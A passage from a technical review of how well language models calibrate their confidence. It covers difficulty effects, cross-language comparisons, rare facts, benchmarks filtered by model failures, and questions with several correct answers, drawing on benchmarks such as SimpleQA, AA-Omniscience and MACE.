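The value of *s* ranges from 0, when the impression is worthless and the model should always state the average, to 1, when the impression is perfect. When *t* falls by one point, confidence falls by only *s* points on average, so overconfidence grows by 1 − *s* points. Under these assumptions, *s* also equals *r*², the squared correlation between confidence and the true chance of success.

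LifeEval allows a rough test because it reports both the correlation and the rise in overconfidence with difficulty. For the reasoning models, a correlation of 0.94 predicts that overconfidence rises by 0.12 per unit of difficulty, and the measured rise is 0.17. For the chat models, a correlation of 0.48 predicts a rise of 0.77, and the measured rise is 0.73. The agreement is good, considering these are averages over different models.

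But a best estimate would also be right on average, and the chat models' confidence is not. Their mean confidence on LifeEval is almost 14 points too high, while the reasoning models' is within a point of the correct value. Noise can explain why the chat models' confidence varies too little between questions, but not why it is too high. Claude Haiku 3 states about 80% whatever the question, which looks more like a default answer than a noisy estimate.

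If this explanation is right, a model that makes the best use of a noisy impression will be perfectly calibrated over all questions but overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. For example, a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every question in two datasets of equal size, and answers 90% correctly on one and 50% on the other, has an ECE of 0.2 on each dataset but 0 on the two combined. A model that is poorly calibrated on a hard benchmark, such as one made up of questions that models fail, may therefore still be well calibrated over a wider range of questions.

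Some confidence signals track problem difficulty more closely than others. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that get it wrong. On two sets of mathematics problems, difficulty had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with semantic entropy, 0.53 to 0.56 with disagreement between answers to reworded versions of the same problem, and only about 0.25 with the average entropy of the token probabilities. The order was the same among problems that the model had solved, with 0.44 for semantic entropy and 0.14 for token entropy, so the better signals do more than detect the model's own errors.

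This suggests, but does not prove, that consistency methods should suffer less from the hard-easy effect. A rank correlation shows that uncertainty rises with difficulty, but not whether it rises enough to match the drop in accuracy. Token entropy over a long mathematical solution also includes many routine steps, so it may be a poorer signal than the probability of a short factual answer.

Models do not seem to judge a question's difficulty well when asked directly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that they rated the hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks had little relation to how often they succeeded.

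### Matching difficulty across languages

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, used translations to examine what differences in calibration remain when two datasets are equally difficult. The main test was AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in English and 16 African languages. Seven models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Their token probabilities were also much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English.

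The share of correct answers does not itself affect AUROC. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched the African level, the AUROC gap stayed the same. But when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, the gap almost vanished. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54, lower than the African figure for all questions. On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, AUROC partly measures the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, and that ability can do little to raise AUROC when the questions are uniformly hard.

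Whether the models are worse calibrated in the African languages than in English depends on which English questions are used for comparison. Across all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages. Compared with only the hardest English questions, it was 0.09 lower, because the models answered many of those questions confidently and wrongly.

Matching on accuracy may overcorrect, however, because it compares ordinary questions in one language with the hardest questions in the other. Grimbly therefore also compared questions of equal English difficulty, measured by the error rates of up to 5,226 other models or those of the other models in the study. This left between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap, depending on the difficulty score and weighting.

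In the African languages, verbalised confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43. In English the two were about equal. When questions were ranked by token probability, a model could answer only the top 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%.

The remaining gap could come from weaker confidence in African languages or from questions that are harder once translated, and Grimbly does not conclude that weaker confidence is the cause. Questions that are equally difficult in English may differ in difficulty in Swahili or Wolof. Across questions, English and African accuracy had a correlation of only 0.35, and the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty. The gap in AUROC was also largest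 where the gap in accuracy was largest, and close to zero where accuracy was equal. Where accuracy was equal, though, it was near chance, and confidence ranked answers poorly in either language.

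## Rare facts and questions chosen because models fail

A benchmark can include questions about facts that few texts state and questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. Both kinds lower accuracy and usually worsen measured calibration. Rare facts can also change how confident a model is in its errors, and selecting questions that earlier models failed can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

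### Popularity of the subject, the answer and the pair

If a question asks who directed a film, popularity can refer to the film, the director, or the pair, meaning how often texts mention the two together. PopQA measures the popularity of the question's subject, here the film, by visits to its Wikipedia page. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, showed in 2023 that models are more likely to answer correctly when the fact is common in text. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are more confident when the answer they give is popular.

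They measured the popularity of a film or a person by the number of Wikipedia language editions linked to its Wikidata entry, and that of a pair by the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both. These counts stand in for the training data, which the researchers could not see. The questions came from three datasets and went to six models, all trained to follow instructions. Confidence was the average probability of the *T* tokens in the answer:

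$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid g_{<i}),$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token. The table gives accuracy and mean confidence for three of the models.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (who directed it) | 72% / 90% | 94% / 99% | 44% / 88% |
| Songs (who performed it) | 36% / 79% | 72% / 95% | 19% / 84% |
| Basketball (player's birthplace) | 13% / 60% | 35% / 79% | 8% / 80% |

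The films are the best-known subjects and the basketball players the least known. GPT-3.5's overconfidence rises from 4 points on films to 44 on birthplaces. But the datasets also ask for different kinds of answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of popularity.

Correlations within each dataset are more informative. Ni and colleagues computed rank correlations between confidence and each kind of popularity, holding the other two kinds fixed. Among wrong answers about films, confidence rose with the popularity of the pair in all six models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.50. A model may, for example, name a film's producer as its director, since many articles mention the producer and the film together. For songs, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. These correlations were no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models than in small ones. For birthplaces, the correlation was close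 to zero, probably because few articles mention both a given player and a given city.

The evidence is mixed for Ni and colleagues' further conclusion that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones. In the five models other than GPT-3.5, the wrong answer was more popular in 44–64% of errors about films and songs. A name picked at random from the answers to other questions would be more popular than the right one about half the time, so these figures give little support for the conclusion. For birthplaces the share was 69–79%, which suggests a bias towards big cities. The wrong directors GPT-3.5 named were mostly obscure, with a median of 5 language links, compared with 21 for the right ones.

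### Why a guess can get high confidence

A model with no information about a player can still infer from the question that the answer is a city, and big cities appear far more often than small ones in its training data. Birthplace was the only dataset on which all the tested models were clearly more accurate when the true answer was popular, which is what we would expect if they often guess a big city.

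A model that guesses from base rates can still be calibrated. If 5% of players come from Los Angeles and the model knows nothing else, it should give "Los Angeles" a probability of 0.05. Some of the excess confidence probably comes from averaging token probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Los" a probability of 0.30 and then "Angeles" 0.99, because few other city names start with "Los". The whole name has a probability of about 0.30, but the average over its tokens is about 0.65. Averaging therefore favours famous names, because their later tokens are easy to predict from the first.

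Ni and colleagues also tested a consistency method, which sampled ten more answers to each question (three for GPT-3.5) and used their agreement as confidence. Mean confidence in wrong answers was 0.32 with this method, compared with 0.77 with token probability, and the ECE was 0.15 compared with 0.36. Many wrong answers with high token probability therefore changed when the model answered again.

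### Correcting confidence with popularity

Right answers still tend to have much stronger links to the subject than wrong ones. For Llama 3 8B on songs, the median right answer appeared with the song in 27 Wikipedia articles, compared with one for the median wrong answer. Ni and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on half of each dataset to predict correctness from confidence and popularity, and tested it on the other half. When the network used all three kinds of popularity, mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25.

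Most of the improvement in calibration did not need popularity, however. A network of the same size that received only the confidence did almost as well on ECE:

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Refitted, confidence only | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Refitted, confidence and pair popularity | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

Refitting corrects the scale of the confidence. Adding popularity improves discrimination, because the article counts help separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same confidence.

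These figures also depend on how Ni and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers. Where a model answered fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a dataset's questions correctly, they discarded answers until the two were equally common. Without this step, the ECE of the raw token probabilities is 0.513 instead of 0.356. The results are also correlations, so they do not establish that popularity causes the overconfidence.

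### Errors that the model repeats

If a model names the same wrong city 90% of the time, a consistency method will give that answer a confidence near 0.9, and taking more samples will only make the estimate of that 90% more precise. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that current methods in general have this problem, because they measure how stable a model's answers are and cannot determine whether a consistent answer is correct.

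Other errors vary when the question is repeated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. A consistency method would have given each date low confidence. A birthday question has no obvious wrong answer, whereas a question about a film or a player may have a familiar one. Two datasets of equally rare facts could therefore give different calibration results for the same consistency method.

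Stated confidence can have the same fault. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, distinguish factual calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy, from faithful calibration, which compares stated confidence with the model's internal confidence, estimated from agreement among samples. A model that gives the same wrong name in every sample and states 95% confidence in it is faithful but factually overconfident. Training for faithfulness alone would not correct this overconfidence.

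### Facts seen once in training

Birthdays are the standard example in a mathematical argument about rare facts. Kalai and Vempala first made it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". The argument concerns base models and has four main premises:

- Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from many candidates and independently of all other questions, so no pattern helps the model to infer it.
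- The training data contain no errors.
- Test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in training.
- The model is calibrated in a weak sense. The answers to which it gives more than a certain probability make up about the same share of its output as of the training data.

A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once among the *N* training examples. The singleton rate *sr* is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With 99% probability, the share of the model's responses that are errors satisfies

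$$err \;\geq\; sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and *δ* is the departure from calibration. For birthdays *E* is 364. If 20% of 100 million training examples are singletons and *δ* is 0, the model errs on at least 18% of questions. With a million examples the guarantee drops to 8%, because the third term is then much larger.

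The model may get singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in its training data, right because it has memorised them. They matter because, as Alan Turing showed, the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If many birthdays appear once in the training data, many others are missing from it. A calibrated base model still gives dates for the people whose birthdays are missing, about as often as the training data give birthdays, and nearly every possible date is wrong.

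The first premise is the least realistic. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker version, in which some unseen statements may be more plausible than others, up to a fixed factor. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relation between singletons, calibration and errors. They found that its coefficients varied greatly with the model and the data, so they relied only on its direction. The bound is therefore poorly suited to predicting a particular model's error rate.

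The argument implies that a base model will make many errors on facts missing from its training data, but it does not give the error rate on a particular benchmark of rare facts. Benchmark builders choose their questions, so the questions do not follow the training distribution, and finding the singleton rate requires access to the training data. A fact can also be obscure to most people and still occur often in text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that titles of academic articles are like this, and that there is no statistical need for models to invent them.

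The argument also does not imply that confidence will be too high. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a confidence of 1/365 in whichever date it writes and is right 1/365 of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated despite its very low accuracy. The title of the 2023 paper can mislead here, because it refers to how often a calibrated model makes errors, not how confident the model is in them.

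Kalai and colleagues attribute overconfidence mainly to later training. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was not. Most benchmarks, they argue, give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always pays. They propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is then

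$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. A penalty of one point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points above 90%.

### Selecting questions that models get wrong

OpenAI's SimpleQA has mostly obscure questions, and its makers kept only those for which at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how people hired by OpenAI wrote each question and then looked at the four answers. For most of the collection period, all four came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from the weaker GPT-3.5, to make the questions slightly easier.

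To see what selection can do, take 100 answers that a calibrated model gives with 0.8 confidence, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Keep all the wrong ones and a quarter of the right ones. Twenty of each remain, so accuracy is 50%, and the model looks overconfident by 30 points although none of its answers or confidences has changed. This is the reweighting from the discussion of accuracy, with a weight of 0.25 on right answers. Its effect varies with confidence:

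| Confidence, and accuracy before selection | Accuracy after selection | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

This example scores the same answers that decided which questions to keep. On SimpleQA, models generate new answers, so the effect may be smaller. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering each question in the 0.8 group correctly every time it tries. Its new answers to the kept questions will still be right 80% of the time, so its confidence stays calibrated. At the other extreme, the model always gets the same 80 of the 100 questions right and the other 20 wrong. The filter then keeps only those 20, and accuracy falls to zero.

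In a more realistic intermediate case, half the questions have a 100% chance of success and half have a 60% chance, and the model gives 0.8 confidence to all of them. The filter removes the first half completely and keeps 87% of the second, so new answers are right 60% of the time. Selection therefore damages calibration to the extent that past failures reveal something about a question that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. Repeated errors are the clearest example, since the model will probably fail again with the same high confidence.

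### Effects on models outside the filter

Selecting questions that GPT-4 gets wrong will also make a model that was not used in the selection look more overconfident, if it tends to fail on the same questions and its confidence does not reflect this. Selection will not harm the model's calibration if its errors at each confidence level are independent of GPT-4's.

Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so the benchmark was hard for both companies' models. This is weak evidence about the effect of selecting questions that models fail, because obscure questions would be hard for Claude even without that selection.

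A second round of filtering gives better evidence. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and correcting faulty reference answers. When choosing among questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Last, they removed 73 questions that the leading models all got right. This final step lowered the main SimpleQA score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the three models used to choose questions, from 58.4 to 55.6. The score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, so it is close to plain accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempts almost every question. The drop therefore means that the model had answered about 70 of the 73 correctly.

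Overall scores changed less uniformly from the old benchmark to the new one. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9, and most other models changed little. Selection may lower scores most for the models used in the filter and closely related models. But Haas and colleagues also removed ambiguous and wrongly marked questions, which made the benchmark easier, and the two effects are hard to separate.

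This evidence covers only accuracy. It shows that questions that are hard for the models used to filter them are often hard for other models too, but not whether the other models' confidence falls along with their accuracy. Testing that would require comparing the confidence of a model that wasn't used for filtering on the kept and rejected questions.

### Calibration on the original SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues measured the calibration of four OpenAI models from 2024 in two ways. They first asked each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but all four models were overconfident. The larger models were better calibrated, with GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o mini and o1-preview ahead of o1-mini.

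The SimpleQA team also asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of the most common answer as confidence. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so this measure of confidence was close to calibrated even though the benchmark was built from GPT-4's failures. Choosing questions that models fail therefore does not always ruin calibration, at least when confidence is measured by consistency and the tested model is newer than those used to filter the questions. This result also suggests that some of the overconfidence on SimpleQA comes from the way models state confidence, since the same model was better calibrated on the same questions when confidence was based on answer frequency.

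The stated-confidence measurement used bins of equal width, while the frequency measurement used bins with equal numbers of answers. The results are also curves, with no single number for calibration error, so they are better for comparing the shapes of the curves than the size of the error.

### Results for frontier models in 2026

The most recent large comparisons measure whether models decline to answer when they do not know, instead of asking them for a probability. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%, but both were right on about 55% of those they attempted.

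*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models in the same way, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The researchers use a program to write the questions from authoritative sources, and test them on models from many laboratories to keep the set hard. Each prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and partly right answers and refusals count as zero. The net score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions. By the penalty formula, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

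The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, released version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, leaves out those that had become too easy, and is not comparable with the first version. The table combines Jackson and colleagues' figures with results for Anthropic's newer models from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results. Figures that were not published are calculated from the others using the definitions above.

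| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on the current version of the benchmark. Progress since 2025 has mostly been in knowledge. Fable 5 answered far more questions correctly than Opus 4.1, but wrong answers made up a larger share of its remaining responses. Both figures rose slightly with Fable 5.1, and its net score stayed level. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

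A high hallucination rate does not prove overconfidence. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in every answer, the scoring rewards it for answering everything, and it gets 60% right and 40% wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 100% because it declines none of the questions it would get wrong, even though it is perfectly calibrated and makes the best possible decisions. A low rate is equally ambiguous. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, at 4%, but the next lowest, at 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can reach a low rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it also declines many that it would get right.

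These results therefore show how models act on their uncertainty under one scoring rule. To measure calibration on the same questions, the testers would also need the model's confidence in every answer, including those it declined to give.

### Benchmarks in the training data

Older benchmarks have been public for years, and newer models may have trained on their questions and answers. The effect on calibration depends on what the model retains. Suppose a model is 60% accurate with a mean confidence of 80%, and then memorises the answers to a quarter of the questions. If it gets those right with full confidence, accuracy rises to 70% and mean confidence to 85%. Overconfidence falls from 20 points to 15 on the benchmark but stays at 20 on new questions. Exposure could also increase overconfidence if familiarity with a question raises the model's confidence but the model still gets the answer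 wrong.

There seems to be little direct evidence on which effect is more common. LifeEval offers only a hint. DeepSeek-R1 often relied on memorised life tables, and its confidence followed difficulty more closely than that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely used them. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and knowing a life table is not the same as having seen the test.

A cleaner test would compare public and private questions of the same kind. AA-Omniscience allows this because version 1.1 replaced the 600 questions published with the first version with a new public set. At launch, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Those models had little chance to train on the new public questions, so the close match shows only that the two sets were equally hard at the start. If later models do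 better on the public set, exposure to its questions is the likely reason, and recording the models' confidence on both sets would show whether confidence changes too.

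## Questions with several correct answers

The questions discussed so far mostly have one correct answer. When a question has several, a model is more likely to be right because any of them counts, but its sampled answers may agree less. Consistency methods, which estimate confidence from this agreement, then give lower confidence even though accuracy is higher.

### The argument behind consistency methods

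Consistency methods rest on a short argument:

1. A model that knows the answer to a question gives that answer in nearly every sample.
2. If the samples disagree, the model therefore does not know the answer.
3. The share of samples that give an answer is therefore a fair estimate of the probability that it is correct.

If a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, it plausibly hasn't learned the correct answer, provided there is only one. When there are several, the model may have learned them all and give a different one each time, so varied answers no longer imply a gap in its knowledge.

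*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, gives an example of how confidence can fall when samples are split between correct answers. When the question asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, 18 of 20 samples say "acetaminophen", so the confidence in that answer is 0.9. When it asks for an over-the-counter drug to take for a headache, six samples say "acetaminophen" and twelve say "ibuprofen". Eighteen of the 20 samples are still correct, but the confidence in "acetaminophen" is 0.3.

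The 0.3 is the confidence in acetaminophen, the less frequent of the two correct answers. Ibuprofen would get 0.6, still well below 0.9. Averaged over all 20 samples, confidence is about 0.46.

More generally, let *w<sub>c</sub>* be the probability that the model gives an answer in semantic class *c*. For an answer drawn at random,

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{c\ \text{correct}} w_c, \qquad \text{expected agreement} = \sum_{c} w_c^2.$$

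If a question has *k* correct answers and a model chooses evenly among them, its accuracy is 1 but its confidence in each answer is 1/*k*. With six correct answers, its confidence is about 0.17, the same as that of a model that guesses evenly among six names of which only one is correct.

### Confidence and accuracy on MACE

Wang and colleagues built MACE to measure the effect. The benchmark has 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. They cover awards, political offices, administrative regions, rivers, languages and types of number, with 500 questions for each combination of subject and number of answers. Most of the facts come from Wikidata. Ten experts checked them and added missing answers, since a correct answer that wasn't on the list would be marked wrong.

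All questions begin with "Name one". The number of correct answers is varied by changing the conditions in a question and keeping the rest of the wording the same. A question about who received an award has more correct answers if it covers a longer period, and a question about which country a river flows through has more if it names two or three rivers instead of one.

They tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on nine models. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-70B, averaged over the six subjects. Each cell for a method shows mean confidence followed by overconfidence, in percentage points.

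| | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Consistency | 51.3 / +3.3 | 48.9 / −6.5 | 40.2 / −19.7 | 35.9 / −25.8 |
| Token probability, length-normalised | 77.6 / +29.6 | 76.4 / +21.0 | 73.0 / +13.1 | 71.0 / +9.3 |
| P(True) | 79.2 / +31.2 | 79.0 / +23.6 | 76.8 / +16.9 | 75.4 / +13.7 |
| Verbalised, with the answer | 94.8 / +46.8 | 94.7 / +39.3 | 93.1 / +33.2 | 92.3 / +30.6 |
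| Verbalised, in a second prompt | 63.6 / +15.6 | 60.9 / +5.5 | 56.1 / −3.8 | 54.4 / −7.3 |

When questions have more correct answers, consistency becomes much worse calibrated, while other methods improve. Consistency is nearly right on average for questions with one correct answer but 26 points too low for questions with six. Confidence stated along with the answer is 47 points too high for questions with one correct answer and 31 points too high for questions with six. Consistency would therefore appear far better calibrated than token probability on a benchmark with one correct answer per question, but the ranking would reverse if each question had six.

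With verbalised confidence, the model's overconfidence falls by 16.2 points, of which 13.7 come from higher accuracy and only 2.5 from lower confidence, so the improvement does not mean that the model judges its answers better. With consistency, the gap between confidence and accuracy changes by 29.1 points, which combines the same 13.7-point rise in accuracy with a 15.4-point fall in confidence. That fall is in the wrong direction, since accuracy rose.

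Wang and colleagues do not report ECE, but it cannot be smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. The consistency method's ECE therefore averages at least 0.26 on questions with six answers, while the minimum for questions with one answer is only 0.033.

The rise in accuracy can't be attributed to the number of correct answers alone, because MACE also changes how easy the questions are. Wang and colleagues consider the questions comparable in difficulty because they share a template, but a model that only roughly remembers when someone won an award is more likely to be right if the question covers six years than if it covers one. The difference in difficulty doesn't explain the fall in agreement, since easier questions would normally raise it.

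### Why the methods react differently

Token probabilities fall when a question has several correct answers, even though they come from a single answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model splitting probability between possible first tokens. A model asked to name someone who received the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics can begin with "Martin", for Martin Perl, or "Frederick", for Frederick Reines. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, the entropy they measured over the 20 most probable first tokens rose from 1.22 with one correct answer to 1.68 with six.

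Length normalisation hides much of this uncertainty. Suppose an answer has four tokens, the first with probability 0.5 and the others close to 1 because a first name largely determines the rest. The whole answer has a probability of about 0.5, and a consistency method would give the same value, but length normalisation takes the fourth root, which is about 0.84. This probably explains why the normalised token probability falls by only 7 points in the table while agreement falls by 15.

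With P(True), the model doesn't have to choose between correct answers, because the prompt already contains one. It only has to judge whether Martin Perl received the prize, so it doesn't matter that Frederick Reines also received it. Adding a list of candidate answers to the prompt makes P(True) steadier still, at about 88% however many correct answers a question has. But accuracy in the same comparison is between 48% and 62%, so this version is overconfident by 26 to 40 percentage points.

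When a benchmark mixes questions with different numbers of correct answers, a correct answer to a question with six can get lower confidence than a wrong answer to a question with only one. This worsens discrimination as well as calibration. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the AUROC of consistency was 0.80 on questions with one correct answer and 0.75 on the full mixture. The AUROC of length-normalised token probability fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Verbalised confidence fell less, from 0.58 to 0.56, but it was already close to the chance level of 0.5.

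### Larger models

As the number of correct answers rises, agreement among a model's sampled answers falls more in larger models. Between one and six correct answers, consistency confidence fell by 0.154 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by 0.056 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models alternate between more answers because they have learned more of the correct ones. A small model that has learned only one of six prizewinners would keep naming that person, so its samples would agree.

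To test this, they grouped each model's sampled answers by meaning and counted the groups with a total probability above 0.1, calling this count "knowledge coverage". Larger models had higher coverage, and the difference grew with the number of correct answers. In GPT-4o, coverage had a strong negative rank correlation with confidence, between −0.68 and −0.82 depending on the number of answers.

The negative correlation between coverage and confidence is weak evidence for the explanation. Both measures depend on how the samples spread over answer classes, and coverage includes wrong answers, so a negative correlation is almost guaranteed. It was as strong for questions with one correct answer, where any extra classes must be errors, as for the others. In LLaMA-3.1-70B it nearly vanished (−0.06) for questions with six correct answers, where it matters most for the explanation. Counting only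 the correct classes would be a better test.

### Semantic Confidence Aggregation

Wang and colleagues propose a method that adds up the model's probability over several answers, which they call Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA). It samples 20 answers, groups them by meaning, and gives each class *C* the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. The score for the question is then the sum over all classes above a threshold *τ*:

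$$P(C) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s), \qquad \text{SCA} = \sum_{C:\ P(C) > \tau} P(C).$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the whole sampled answer *s*. A threshold of zero worked about as well as the best threshold and makes the grouping unnecessary, because the score is then the sum over all 20 samples.

An answer that turns up several times counts each time, so the sum can exceed 1 and is not a probability. This also affects what the score measures. With *M* samples, an answer turns up about *M* · *p*(*s*) times and adds *p*(*s*) each time, so without a threshold the expected score is

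$$M \sum_{s} p(s)^2.$$

The table applies this to three simple cases with 20 samples, assuming one wording per answer.

| How the model answers | Highest agreement | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, always | 1.0 | 20 |
| Two answers, half the time each | 0.5 | 10 |
| One answer half the time, otherwise a different rare one each time | 0.5 | 5 |

SCA therefore still penalises a model for alternating between two correct answers. But it separates a model with two strong candidates from a model with one candidate and many stray guesses, even though both have the same highest agreement. The first model is more likely to have learned several correct answers, but its score doesn't prove this, because two strong wrong answers would also score 10.

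The measured gain is small, as expected from this analysis. On the full mixture, SCA without a threshold had an AUROC of 0.767 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, compared with 0.753 for consistency, and the gain for Qwen2.5-7B was similar. On 500 NQ-Open questions, consistency did better (0.780 compared with 0.756). AUROC measures only ranking, although Wang and colleagues describe these results as better calibration.

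They also tried dividing the class sums by their total. Without a threshold, this makes the score 1 for every question, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. SCA is informative because it uses the absolute size of the probabilities, which is lost when they are forced to sum to 1.

### Asking for all the answers

Agreement may be more reliable when the model has to list all the correct answers instead of choosing one. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 questions that ask for complete lists, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Of these, 642 are on world knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. The paper compares them with existing questions of similar kinds that have one answer.

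Consistency was measured as the overlap among the lists in five sampled responses. On world knowledge, the average AUROC over five models was 0.81 for questions with one answer and 0.79 for questions with several. Qwen1.5-7B fell from 0.82 to 0.62, while the other four models either improved or lost at most about 0.02. Over all three subjects, the average was almost the same for both kinds of question.

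Asking for a list differs from MACE because a model that knows the answer can then give the same response every time, as the consistency argument assumes. A model that knows all three judges can name Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden in every sample, so a list that changes between samples suggests that the model does not know them. Consistency therefore depends on how many different responses would count as correct, rather than on how many facts answer the question.

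Token-probability methods did worse on lists. On world knowledge, the AUROC of the entropy at the first token of each answer fell from 0.75 to 0.68 across six open-weight models. Any of several correct names could come first in a list, so a model's probability is spread over them even if it can produce them all. Yang, Yoo and Lee found that the highest token probability fell as the number of correct answers grew, while the sum of the top five stayed about the same. This suggests that most of the lost probability went to other plausible answers rather than to a long tail of unlikely tokens.

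Token probabilities failed in a different way on mathematics and common-sense questions, where the models reasoned before answering. The probabilities rose after the first item on the list, averaging above 0.9 in some models, so later items got high confidence whether or not it was justified.

The comparison is limited because Yang, Yoo and Lee graded answers by exact match and, as they state, did not measure calibration. Their two sets also contain different questions, so part of each difference may come from subject or difficulty. A stronger test would ask the same models each question twice, once for a single answer and once for a complete list.

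### A theory of uncertainty with several answers

Both sets of results suggest that disagreement can come either from the question or from the model's ignorance. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give this distinction a mathematical form. They assume that each question has a true distribution *p*\* over its correct answers, and they compare it with the distribution *p* of the model's answers, grouped by meaning. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

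$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{entropy of the true answers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{divergence of the model}}.$$

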